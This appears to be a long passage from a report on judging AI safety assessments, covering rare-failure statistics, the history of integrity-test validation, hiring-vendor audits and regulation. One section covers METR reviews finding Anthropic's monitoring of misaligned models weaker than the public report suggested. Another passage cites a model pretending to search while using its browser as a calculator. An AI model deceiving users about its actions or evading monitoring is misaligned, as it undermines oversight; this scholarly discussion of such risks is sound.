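Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had caused no deaths or even no complications. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1 per cent, which allows up to 1,000 failures in a million similar uses. Prolific's battery has only about 24 scenarios for each behaviour, so a model that passed all 24 could still fail in up to 12 per cent of similar cases.

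The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, so the bound is not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using upper bounds to be cautious can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using all the available information. For example, a buyer shouldn't assume that a model with 300 clean trials fails ten times as often as one with 3,000, because the only difference between them may be the amount of testing.

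Passing a small test is still good evidence that a model does not fail often. Kaur calculates that a model that fails on 1 per cent of prompts has only a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure. The chance is 59 per cent for a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts and 95 per cent for one that fails once in 10,000.

Finding rare failures by writing more prompts takes a lot of work, and skilled attackers may find them sooner. Suppose a team of attackers would break 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. By Kaur's calculation, one unsuccessful attempt by this team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts with no failures in a test for a one-in-1,000 failure. But if the team would break nearly every model, safe or not, its results would be almost useless for telling safe models from unsafe ones, despite its impressive success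 rate.

### Why 3,000 prompts can count as 120

The rule of three assumes independent trials. If a vendor takes 120 scenarios and rewrites each one 25 times, it has 3,000 prompts, but a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. Statisticians allow for this with

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of prompts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. With m at 25 and ρ at only 0.1, an example that Kaur uses, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 prompts then count as about 880, and the bound rises to roughly 3,400 failures in a million. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly for the published figure. In the extreme case, where all versions of a scenario give the same result, each group counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains.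 The vendor then has 120 trials and a bound of 2.5 per cent.

The same applies to translations and repeated answers. A vendor still needs both to check whether the score is reliable, but *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, treats it as a basic statistical error to pool repeated answers as if they were independent. Kaur found a case in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which matters more to users.

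Trials can also mislead if the vendor stops when the results look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound on the probability that the next use produces a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The bound remains valid however often testers check it before they stop, and it is useful when the developer fixes each known problem as it appears.

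For agents, the number of attempts also matters. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a harmful task with four steps, each of which an agent has failed in all ten trials. They ask how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 per cent. From the same test results, the answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in use than in the test, which the test can't establish.

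### What an average hides

Suppose two models each do 1,000 tasks, and a judge scores every task from 0 to 100. Model A gets 95 each time. Model B gets 96 on 991 tasks and 0 on the other nine, where it hides a mistaken payment. Model B has the higher average, 95.1, so a buyer who sees only the averages would choose the model that sometimes hides mistaken payments.

Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce a bad response. They estimated the probability of a bad response for each query in a test and extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Even rough forecasts like these are more useful to an insurer than an average.

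Another approach is to publish a separate rate for each kind of failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But they predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. They also warn that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

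The base-rate problem also affects grading when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a failure, and an AI judge is right 99 per cent of the time about both good and bad conversations. It flags 99 of the failures and 999 harmless conversations. A vendor that published the judge's count would report a failure rate about 11 times the true rate, so people need to check the flagged cases. They should also check a sample of the rest, because a judge that misses failures can make a bad model appear to have none.

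### What belongs beside a pass mark

NCME's *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025) quotes requirements for cut scores from an earlier edition of the professional *Standards*. Under these requirements, test publishers should document how and why they chose each cut score, report the measurement error near it, and estimate how many test takers would get the same verdict if tested twice. With the standard error of 4.5 points used earlier, a model whose true score is one point above the cut would get the same verdict on two tests only about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent of the time for a model ten points above it.

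A vendor can base the passing score on how much harm a buyer can tolerate. If a shop can accept at most 10 concealed errors in 100,000 refunds, the vendor needs about 30,000 independent trials without a concealed error to support a pass with 95 per cent confidence. If it can't run that many, it should publish the weaker bound its trials support and let the buyer decide how much human checking to keep. It should also publish the false positive and false negative rates at the passing score, estimated on models whose conduct it knows from other evidence, along with the base rate in that sample.

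A vendor should also report failure rates, with their uncertainty, for each language and user group. A model that fails in 0.5 per cent of English conversations and 5.5 per cent of Spanish ones has an overall failure rate of 1 per cent if nine-tenths of the test is in English. If the vendor runs only 100 trials in Spanish and finds no failures, it still can't rule out a failure rate of 3 per cent. Small differences between groups can be noise. *Framing the Narrative (2026)* put 116 survey questions to a model under as many as 2,700 user profiles. After a correction for the repeated questions and profiles, large effects of ideology remained, but several small effects of race and age did not.

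Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about leading models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. Publishing those two figures takes little effort, but buyers also need to know which uses the result covers. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The test prompts may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur couldn't check this. Without some evidence that the test resembles the buyer's use, even a perfect record can't set an upper limit on the failure rate in that use. For example, a pass for drafting replies about refunds shouldn't count as a pass for an agent that can issue them.

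## Who ran the validation studies and what they left out

Most published evidence about a test comes from the company that sells it. This is partly unavoidable, because the vendor owns the questions, knows the customers and is often the only one willing to pay for a study. But the vendor also decides which studies to run and which results to publish. Psychologists have argued since about 1990 over how much this inflated the evidence for integrity tests. In 2012 two of them concluded that nobody could explain the conflicting results from the available record.

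### Two answers to the same question

When OTA reviewed integrity tests for Congress in 1990, it found that most of the research came from people working for the publishers and that independent researchers hadn't replicated it. Two teams of scholars had examined the studies in depth and were cautiously optimistic about their quality, but both saw basic, unsolved problems with the methods. The lack of independent confirmation was one reason OTA left open whether the tests work.

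Publishers gave OTA many unpublished studies but asked it not to report the results of any particular one. One of OTA's contractors, the psychologist James Outtz, wrote a report on the tests' validity and reliability, but OTA couldn't release it because it used information that publishers had supplied in confidence. Readers therefore had to take OTA's criticisms of the unpublished studies on trust, as employers did with the publishers' praise.

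The industry protested OTA's report. In *Integrity Testing*, Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990) called it misleading and often inaccurate. Two of the three apparently worked for test publishers, since OTA's lists of workshop participants and reviewers include John Jones of London House and William Harris of the Stanton Corporation. They complained that OTA had overlooked most of the research, which is a weak objection if publishers had asked it not to cite much of that research. They had a stronger objection that OTA held integrity tests to a higher standard than other hiring methods, since employers were relying on interviews and references, which also had obvious flaws. They also credited OTA with finding that no better alternatives existed. In OTA's summary, that is the opinion of one psychologist, Robert Guion, and the next expert quoted reached a fundamentally different conclusion.

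Guion was also one of five psychologists who reported on the tests for the American Psychological Association in 1991. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992), in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, describe that report as generally favourable and OTA's as "somewhat superficial". They wanted to replace these overall judgements with numbers. Three earlier meta-analyses had each covered a single test, so Ones and colleagues contacted the publishers and developers of all 43 integrity tests known to be in use in the United States, plus some that an earlier list had missed, and asked for everything they had on validity.

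*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993) combined 665 correlations covering 576,460 data points. After corrections, the average correlation between integrity test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance was 0.41, which was still the standard estimate five years later. The tests also predicted disruptive behaviour in general, such as absence and disciplinary trouble, better than they predicted theft alone.

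Asking publishers for unpublished reports was sensible because journals tend to prefer positive results, but it let the publishers control what the researchers saw. If a publisher had written up only its successful studies, it would have had no reports of the unsuccessful ones to send.

Nineteen years later, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) repeated the exercise with stricter rules. It included only studies that met professional standards for validating tests and that related an integrity scale to the behaviour of individual employees. This left 104 studies, with similar numbers from publishers and other researchers. The corrected column below adjusts only for errors in measuring the outcome.

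| Outcome | Average r | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Performance in training | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Misconduct at work | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Leaving the job | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Because data on range restriction were sparse, they offered a further correction for it as an illustration, which raised the figure for job performance only to 0.18. The difference from 0.41 matters to an employer because, by the formula used earlier, a top-half scorer has a 63 per cent chance of performing above the median if the correlation is 0.41, but 55 per cent if it is 0.15.

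### The gap between publishers and everyone else

Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found a corrected correlation with job performance of 0.27 in publishers' studies and 0.12 in studies by others. If those two groups account for the whole average of 0.15, publishers' studies carried about a fifth of the weight. Even the publishers' figure is well below 0.41, so authorship can't explain the entire difference between the two meta-analyses.

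The obvious reading is that publishers' studies were biased. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, replied that a gap of this kind has other possible explanations, and likely ones. They are right that it doesn't prove bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that concurrent studies give a correlation of 0.30 and predictive studies give 0.10 whoever runs them, and that publishers mostly run concurrent ones:

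| | Correlation | Share of publishers' studies | Share of other studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent studies | 0.30 | 85% | 10% |
| Predictive studies | 0.10 | 15% | 90% |
| Average correlation | | 0.27 | 0.12 |

This produces exactly the observed gap without any bias in anyone's work. To rule it out, researchers would have to compare publishers' concurrent studies with other people's concurrent studies, do the same for predictive studies, and repeat this for every other feature that might matter. Ones and colleagues criticised the 2012 meta-analysis for not making such comparisons. The comparisons may not have been feasible, since dividing 104 studies by author, design, outcome and type of test leaves few in each group.

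Even if the explanation is innocent and publishers' figures are higher because of the study designs they choose, their average still overstates what an employer will get from a test it uses on applicants. The employer needs the figure from studies that resemble its own use.

The largest difference was for misconduct. Integrity scores correlated at 0.42 with what people admitted, at 0.15 with employers' records and at 0.11 with reports by others. Defenders can reasonably answer that employers miss most theft. If the true correlation were 0.42, records that correlated at about 0.36 with actual misconduct would lower it to 0.15. Theft records could well be that inaccurate. If one employee in five steals, and the employer catches one thief in ten and never accuses anyone innocent, its records would correlate with actual theft at about 0.29. Absence and lateness are much easier to record, so the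 argument is weaker for them.

Critics can answer that the higher figure is inflated because the same person fills in both forms. Someone who is willing to admit things, or who wants to look good, will tend to answer both the test and the misconduct questionnaire that way. Ones and colleagues recognised in 1992 that both kinds of criterion have flaws, and that their data couldn't separate them. A vendor of AI assessments has the same problem if it compares a model's stated values with the model's own account of its behaviour.

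### Why nobody could reconcile the figures

The other objections were about which studies belonged in the analysis. Ones and colleagues wrote that the 2012 team had used only part of the available data, counted scales that weren't integrity tests and mishandled range restriction. In reply, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, re-examined the studies they could obtain from the 1993 meta-analysis and found that only about 30 per cent met their criteria. Some of the excluded types of study seemed to give inflated figures, with corrected correlations as high as 0.80 in studies that compared integrity tests with the polygraph. The team also described its attempts to get the original studies from its critics, and argued that the disputed decisions had little or no effect on the results.

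Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to resolve the disagreement between the two meta-analyses. They narrowed both to the studies most relevant to an employer, which tested applicants, followed them over time and used an outcome other than self-report. They judged that the difference was unlikely to come from the rules for excluding studies, the statistical corrections or chance differences in which studies each team had. That answers much of each team's criticism of the other. But neither team had published a full list of the correlations it used, so Sackett and Schmitt couldn't identify the cause.

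If each team had published a list with one line per study, that would probably have been enough to start explaining why their estimates differed. Anyone could have matched the studies on both lists, checked whether the teams had recorded the same correlation for each, and then looked at the studies on only one list. Sackett and colleagues' later estimate of 0.31 is roughly midway between the two. It may be a fair figure for an employer to use, but it doesn't explain the difference.

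### How missing studies show up

Selective reporting can inflate a vendor's evidence even if every study it publishes is honest. If a test's true correlation with job performance is 0.20, and the vendor runs many studies but reports only the positive, statistically significant results, the published correlations can average well above 0.20.

| People in each study | Smallest significant r | Studies that reach it | Average r in those studies |
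|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.31 | 23% | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 51% | 0.27 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 98% | 0.20 |

With 40 people in each study, the average reported correlation is nearly twice the true one. With 400, almost no results are missing and the average is close to the true correlation. This difference between small and large studies makes selective reporting detectable.

Researchers look for missing studies with a funnel plot, a graph that places each study by its correlation (left to right) and its precision (bottom to top). Large studies cluster near the true value at the top, and small ones scatter widely at the bottom. If no studies are missing, the points spread about equally to both sides and form an upside-down funnel. If the publisher has left out small studies with weak results, the bottom left corner of the funnel is empty.

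Researchers use trim-and-fill to estimate how much the missing studies affect the average. They remove the most extreme small studies on the right that have no counterpart on the left, recalculate the average, and repeat this until the remaining points are roughly symmetrical. Then they put the removed studies back, add a mirror image of each on the left, and calculate the average again. For example, suppose ten studies, weighted equally for simplicity, have an average correlation of 0.26. If the two unmatched studies have correlations of 0.45 and 0.55, the other eight average 0.20. The mirror images around 0.20 are −0.05 and −0.15, and the average of all twelve is 0.20.

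McDaniel, Rothstein and Whetzel (2006) applied these methods to the validity data of four test vendors in *Publication Bias*. For one vendor, the average correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on one scale and from 0.36 to 0.24 on another. On the first scale, this means the test accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in the outcome rather than 11 per cent. That vendor reported only statistically significant results, which would produce this kind of gap.

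An older check, failsafe N, missed the problem. It is the number of unseen studies with an average result of zero that would be needed to make the combined result non-significant. If Z is each study's test statistic and k is the number of studies, then

failsafe N = (ΣZ)² / 2.71 − k

If a vendor reports 20 studies, each with a Z of 2.0, just above the usual threshold of 1.96, failsafe N is 40² / 2.71 − 20, or about 570. The vendor could truthfully write that it would take 570 failed studies to overturn its findings. But 20 results that all just reach significance are very suspicious, because chance should have put some of them below the threshold. Failsafe N also concerns only whether the correlation is above zero, while a buyer needs to know whether it is 0.33 or 0.20.

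Trim-and-fill has limits too. It estimates the results of missing studies rather than finding them. A funnel plot can be lopsided for other reasons, for example if researchers run small, careful studies in the jobs where a test works best. Five studies from a vendor are too few to show the plot's shape. Few vendors of AI assessments have even one study comparing scores with conduct in use, so these methods are of little use to buyers for now, and a complete list of studies would be more useful.

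### What hiring vendors published about their algorithms

Newer hiring vendors use video interviews, games and machine learning, and their customers can see even less of how the product works. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, examined what 18 of these vendors disclosed. They wanted to know what was public, so they followed every link on each company's website, downloaded the reports and watched the webinars, but didn't request demonstrations.

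Of the 18 vendors, 15 mentioned bias at least in general terms, and seven discussed legal compliance or unequal selection rates for their own assessments. Raghavan and colleagues recorded no information on validity for 13 of them, including HireVue, which advertised "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment". Two others claimed to have validated their products, one gave some description, one had a small case study, and only Good & Co. published several studies. Its studies of its personality questionnaire were fairly rigorous, but it had nothing similar for the algorithm that recommended candidates for "culture fit", and employers would act on those recommendations.

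Raghavan and colleagues acknowledge that vendors may have had more evidence than they posted, and offer a legal explanation for the pattern. Under US federal guidelines, an employer risks a discrimination claim if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. The employer can then defend the test by showing that it is valid. A vendor that adjusts its product to satisfy the four-fifths rule makes this defence unnecessary, so whether to validate the product becomes a business decision. Satisfying the rule does not show that a test predicts performance, because selecting candidates by coin toss would also satisfy it, on average.

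AI ethics vendors could easily do the same. If buyers or lawyers ask only whether an assessment exists and whether it treats groups equally, vendors have little reason to spend money finding out whether it predicts anything.

### Audits that the vendor pays for

HireVue and pymetrics, a company that assessed applicants with games, both paid outsiders to audit them. ORCAA, a consulting firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, reviewed one of HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, relying largely on interviews about the concerns of those affected. HireVue publicised the result in January 2021 as evidence that its assessments were fair. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who read the audit, objected that it covered one narrow use and didn't support conclusions about HireVue's products in general. The audit didn't examine the analysis of applicants'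 faces or the predictions of employees' performance, the main targets of critics.

A team led by Christo Wilson at Northeastern University had much better access when it audited pymetrics, including access to the company's source code. The team checked whether the software enforced the four-fifths rule as pymetrics said it did, and whether someone could get around the safeguards by accident or on purpose. Pymetrics passed, and some of its employees co-wrote the 2021 paper that reported the audit. The audit didn't test whether people who did well in the games did well in the job.

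So an employer could not have learned from either audit whether the product could pick good staff. The auditors aren't at fault, because they can answer only the question in their contract. But a customer who hears that a company "passed an independent audit" will probably assume somebody checked whether the product works.

An auditor paid by the firm it audits has a conflict of interest, since wanting more work gives it a reason to be lenient. But an auditor that works without the firm's help may be unable to explain what it finds. Rhea and colleagues, who audited Humantic AI without its cooperation, could show that its scores were unstable but often had to guess why, whereas the pymetrics auditors could read the code. Ideally, a buyer would have one study of each kind, and it should at least know which kind it is reading.

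### When the outside reviewer sees more than the public

AI developers now face the same choice over access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. These reports assess risk rather than values, but their readers also have to decide how far to trust a conclusion when part of the evidence is private.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a review by three METR researchers of Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".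 They had read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An outsider who reasoned correctly from the public version alone would therefore have rated the monitoring too highly. A developer can have good reasons to withhold such examples, such as when they would show an attacker how to avoid the monitoring. But the omission favoured the developer, and readers learned about it only because someone else had seen both versions and was free to mention it.

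That freedom depended on Anthropic, which had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions. After its comments, the reviewers changed some wording and methodology but none of their conclusions. They disclosed all of this at the top of the published review. Without that note, readers couldn't have known whether Anthropic had softened the review.

Anthropic had announced different terms a few days earlier, after engaging the three researchers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Sizov (2026) writes in a Ukrainian news report for InternetUA that Anthropic gave up its right to veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can still demand redactions in categories fixed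 in advance, such as customers' data and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

When an evaluator gets more access to a company's private data, readers can end up with less evidence they can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, drawing on extensive private data. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes readers' inability to see it a greater limitation.

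METR still disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review concluding that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR released both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

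*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where living with or dating someone at the audited company would usually count as a conflict of interest. A ban on shareholdings wouldn't address friendships or shared offices. The published disagreements are some evidence that METR can still exercise its own judgement despite those ties, but outsiders can't know what it would have written without them.

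In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Scientists elsewhere could then form their own views and tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. She accepts that investigators can't publish everything, and gives the example of an investigation in which METR described its methods but didn't include its prompts or code. Publishing the evidence makes independence less important, because readers who can check the evidence rely less on the character of whoever collected it. It can't replace independence where the evidence has to stay private.

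### What a vendor should disclose

A vendor should keep a public register of every validation study of its assessment. Before a study starts, its entry should give the version of the test, the models, the criterion and the planned analysis, and someone other than the vendor should hold a dated copy. For example, a register might list nine completed studies of 50 models each, while the vendor's brochure cites only four, with correlations of 0.38, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.30, an average of 0.34. If the other five came out at 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, −0.02 and −0.06, the average of all nine is 0.17, and a buyer who saw only the brochure would expect twice the validity the evidence supports.

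Naming the criterion in advance matters as much as listing the study, because a vendor could otherwise test 20 models, compare their scores with ten unrelated measures of conduct, and report only the best correlation. Even if the test predicts nothing, that correlation will average about 0.35. AI vendors can search for a correlation this way far more easily than the publishers of integrity tests, who had to wait for employees to steal. A vendor could also run trial studies in private and register only the promising ones, so it should sign a statement that the register lists every study it knows of, including those by contractors and customers.

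The vendor should report null results in as much detail as positive ones. "We found no significant relation" could mean that the test failed, or that the study included only 15 models and had little chance of detecting a relation. The vendor should publish the correlation, the number of models and the margin of error, and explain why it stopped any study it didn't finish.

Buyers need to know who paid for each study, who employed its authors, and whether any payment depended on the result. The vendor should also disclose whether the auditor sells it other services, and any close personal ties between them. Vendors' own studies shouldn't be disqualified, since much of what is known about the weaknesses of Prolific's evaluation comes from Prolific's own researchers. But the vendor should report its own results separately from other people's, as Van Iddekinge and colleagues did, and say when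 a claim rests only on its own studies.

For an outside audit, the auditor, not the vendor, should write the statement of access. It should cover who chose the questions, what the auditor could inspect, whether the vendor could veto or edit the report, and what the audit didn't test. If anything is missing from the public version, the auditor should state whether it affected the conclusions. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a short statement that, except where noted, none of the information redacted by the four companies was important to its conclusions.

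The vendor should also release data that others can reanalyse, with at least one row for each model in each study:

| Column | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and test date | To match the result to the system on sale |
| Score on each part of the test, for each run | To recalculate reliability |
| Criterion result and number of tasks observed | To recalculate the correlation and its margin of error |
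| General capability score | To check whether the test only measures capability |
| Study number in the register | To find missing studies and avoid counting a model twice |

The table doesn't need to include secret test items or customers' records, which vendors will object to publishing. Code numbers can replace the text of the items, and customers can supply counts of tasks and failures without the transcripts. If even the counts are sensitive, the vendor can let independent researchers rerun the analysis under a confidentiality agreement, as long as they're free to publish their findings and describe what they couldn't publish.

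The more serious objection is that a vendor that publishes its failures will look worse than a competitor that hides them, so few will do it alone. Buyers can change this by asking every bidder for the same register and treating a missing one as missing evidence. A new vendor with a single study of 20 models could comply in a page, and a buyer would learn more from it than from a brochure that reports a correlation of 0.41 without a list of studies.

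## How regulators have treated assessment vendors

American law has rarely required assessment vendors to show that their assessments are valid. In hiring, where the rules are oldest, most duties fall on the employer that uses a test, and the vendor is accountable mainly for its advertising claims.

| Rule | Who carries the duty | What triggers it | Does anyone have to show validity? |
|---|---|---|---|
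| Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978) | Employers | A test that one group passes much less often than another | Yes |
| Employee Polygraph Protection Act (1988) | Private employers | Use of a lie detector on applicants or staff | No, because most uses are illegal however accurate the machine is |
| Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) | Employers | A test that counts as a medical examination or screens out disabled people | Sometimes |
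| New York City's Local Law 144 (2021) | Employers and employment agencies | Use of an automated tool in hiring or promotion | No |
| Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) | Vendors | A claim made to customers | Only as far as the vendor claims it |

Only the last of these would normally apply to a vendor that tests AI models instead of people. The others have a long enough record to show how employers and vendors respond to each kind of duty.

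### The polygraph ban and the tests it left alone

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from asking applicants or staff to take a lie-detector test. An employer can't avoid the ban by proving that its test is accurate, because Congress prohibited the practice instead of setting an accuracy standard. Governments can still test their own staff, and some security firms and drug companies can test applicants. Other private employers can ask an employee to take a polygraph test while investigating a theft or similar loss, if they reasonably suspect that employee.

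For these remaining uses, the Act regulates the examiner. Examiners need a licence if their state requires one, and at least $50,000 of insurance or an equivalent bond. They can complete at most five tests a day, and each must last at least 90 minutes. These rules probably keep out the most careless examiners, but they don't make the polygraph better at detecting lies.

The Act defines a lie detector as a device, and the Labor Department's regulations explicitly exclude written honesty tests and handwriting analysis. Employers could therefore replace the polygraph with a questionnaire, and thousands did. Congress never extended the ban to questionnaires. A law on AI assessments could have the same gap if it covered only one type of product, such as questionnaires for chatbots, because vendors could sell the same verdict using another method.

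Massachusetts has a broader law. Its definition of a lie-detector test includes written examinations and covers anything whose results an examiner uses in "purporting to" detect deception or judge a person's honesty. In 2023 a job applicant, Brendan Baker, sued the pharmacy chain CVS under this law. He alleged that CVS had judged applicants' integrity using HireVue's video interviews, with software that analysed their faces and voices. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in February 2024. The parties settled later that year, so no court decided whether the software was a lie detector.

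Under a definition like this one, a vendor's marketing can matter more than its software. A company that advertises an interview as a measure of honesty purports to judge honesty even if its scores are random, and an accurate product is not exempt.

### An employer's duty to validate

The Uniform Guidelines, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, are the closest American law has come to requiring validity evidence for commercial tests. They apply when a test has an adverse impact, which agencies usually judge by the four-fifths rule. Suppose an employer's test passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The women's pass rate is 70 per cent of the men's, which is below four-fifths, so the employer has to justify the test or change its practice. If 50 women had passed, the ratio would have been 83 per cent, and the employer would usually not have needed to provide any evidence of what the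 test measures.

Once the duty applies, Section 9 of the guidelines does not allow the general reputation of a test, its author or its publisher to substitute for evidence of validity. It also rules out promotional literature, assumptions based on a test's name, figures on how many organisations use it, and the testimonials or credentials of sellers, users and consultants. Much of the marketing for AI values assessments would not count as evidence under this section, including the word "ethical" on a seal and a page of customers' logos.

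The guidelines accept the three older kinds of validity evidence, but an employer can't justify a test of a trait such as personality or judgement mainly by its content. A typing test can be valid because the job involves typing. The restriction matters for values tests because a panel's opinion that some questions are about integrity does not establish that the answers measure it. The employer also needs evidence of how scores relate to what people do at work.

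That evidence can be weak. The guidelines generally call for a statistically significant correlation but set no minimum size. In a study of 1,000 employees, a correlation of about 0.06 would be significant, although it would account for less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in performance. However, the guidelines call for close review of a low correlation from a large study if the test also has a large adverse impact.

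The guidelines affect vendors indirectly. An employer may rely on a publisher's studies if they meet the guidelines' standards and cover a sufficiently similar job, but the employer remains responsible if the evidence is poor. In principle, this gives every employer a reason to read the validation report before buying a test. But an employer is unlikely to be held responsible for poor evidence if its test passes all groups at similar rates, and Raghavan and colleagues pointed out that a vendor can adjust its product until it does.

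### The plan to withdraw the guidelines

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, so the guidelines would still be in force at the end of 2026. According to the EEOC's summary, the change would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the EEOC has said very little about its reasons.

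In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they can make an employer liable for unequal results regardless of its likely intent. The office believes that this pressures employers to make decisions based on race. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office would presume that aptitude tests and other selection procedures are job-related, and would allow liability only for irrational or arbitrary ones. An employer could then defend almost any test with a plausible explanation of why it might help, and would hardly need a validation study.

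The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. Since 1991, the Civil Rights Act itself has required an employer to show that a practice with a disparate impact is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, advises that disparate-impact claims remain available under both federal and state law. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the right question about any screening device under the Act is still "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

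If the EEOC goes ahead, employers will still have to justify some of their tests, but with less official guidance on what counts as a good justification. They could turn to the professional *Standards*, which are more demanding in some ways but are not law.

### Lawsuits and complaints about hiring tests

Courts can stop an employer from using a test without deciding whether it is valid. *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005) concerned a rental chain that required employees seeking promotion to take a set of tests, including the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. Employees whose results differed too much from the company's preferred profile could not be promoted. Rent-A-Center argued that it had used the answers only to assess traits relevant to the job. A federal appeals court held that the questionnaire was still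 a medical examination, in part because it was designed to reveal mental illness, and that the company's use of it violated the Americans with Disabilities Act.

Job-relatedness was more central to the EEOC's case against the retailer Target. In 2015 Target agreed to pay $2.8 million after the agency found that three of its tests for professional jobs had disproportionately screened out applicants by race and sex and were not sufficiently job-related. The agency also found that Target had failed to keep the records needed to assess the tests' impact. The case settled, so again no court weighed the evidence for the tests. The agency followed the guidelines' approach, first looking at who failed and then asking Target, as the user of the tests, to justify them.

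Campaigners have asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to act against assessment vendors. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained to the FTC about HireVue. It alleged that the company had deceptively denied using facial recognition, and that candidates had no way to find out how its secret algorithms scored them or whether the scores were accurate. The FTC announced no case against HireVue. In January 2021 the company said that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces because this added little to what it could learn from their words. HireVue apparently dropped the feature because it improved predictions too little to be worth the controversy. Validation studies can measure how much a feature improves predictions before a product goes on sale.

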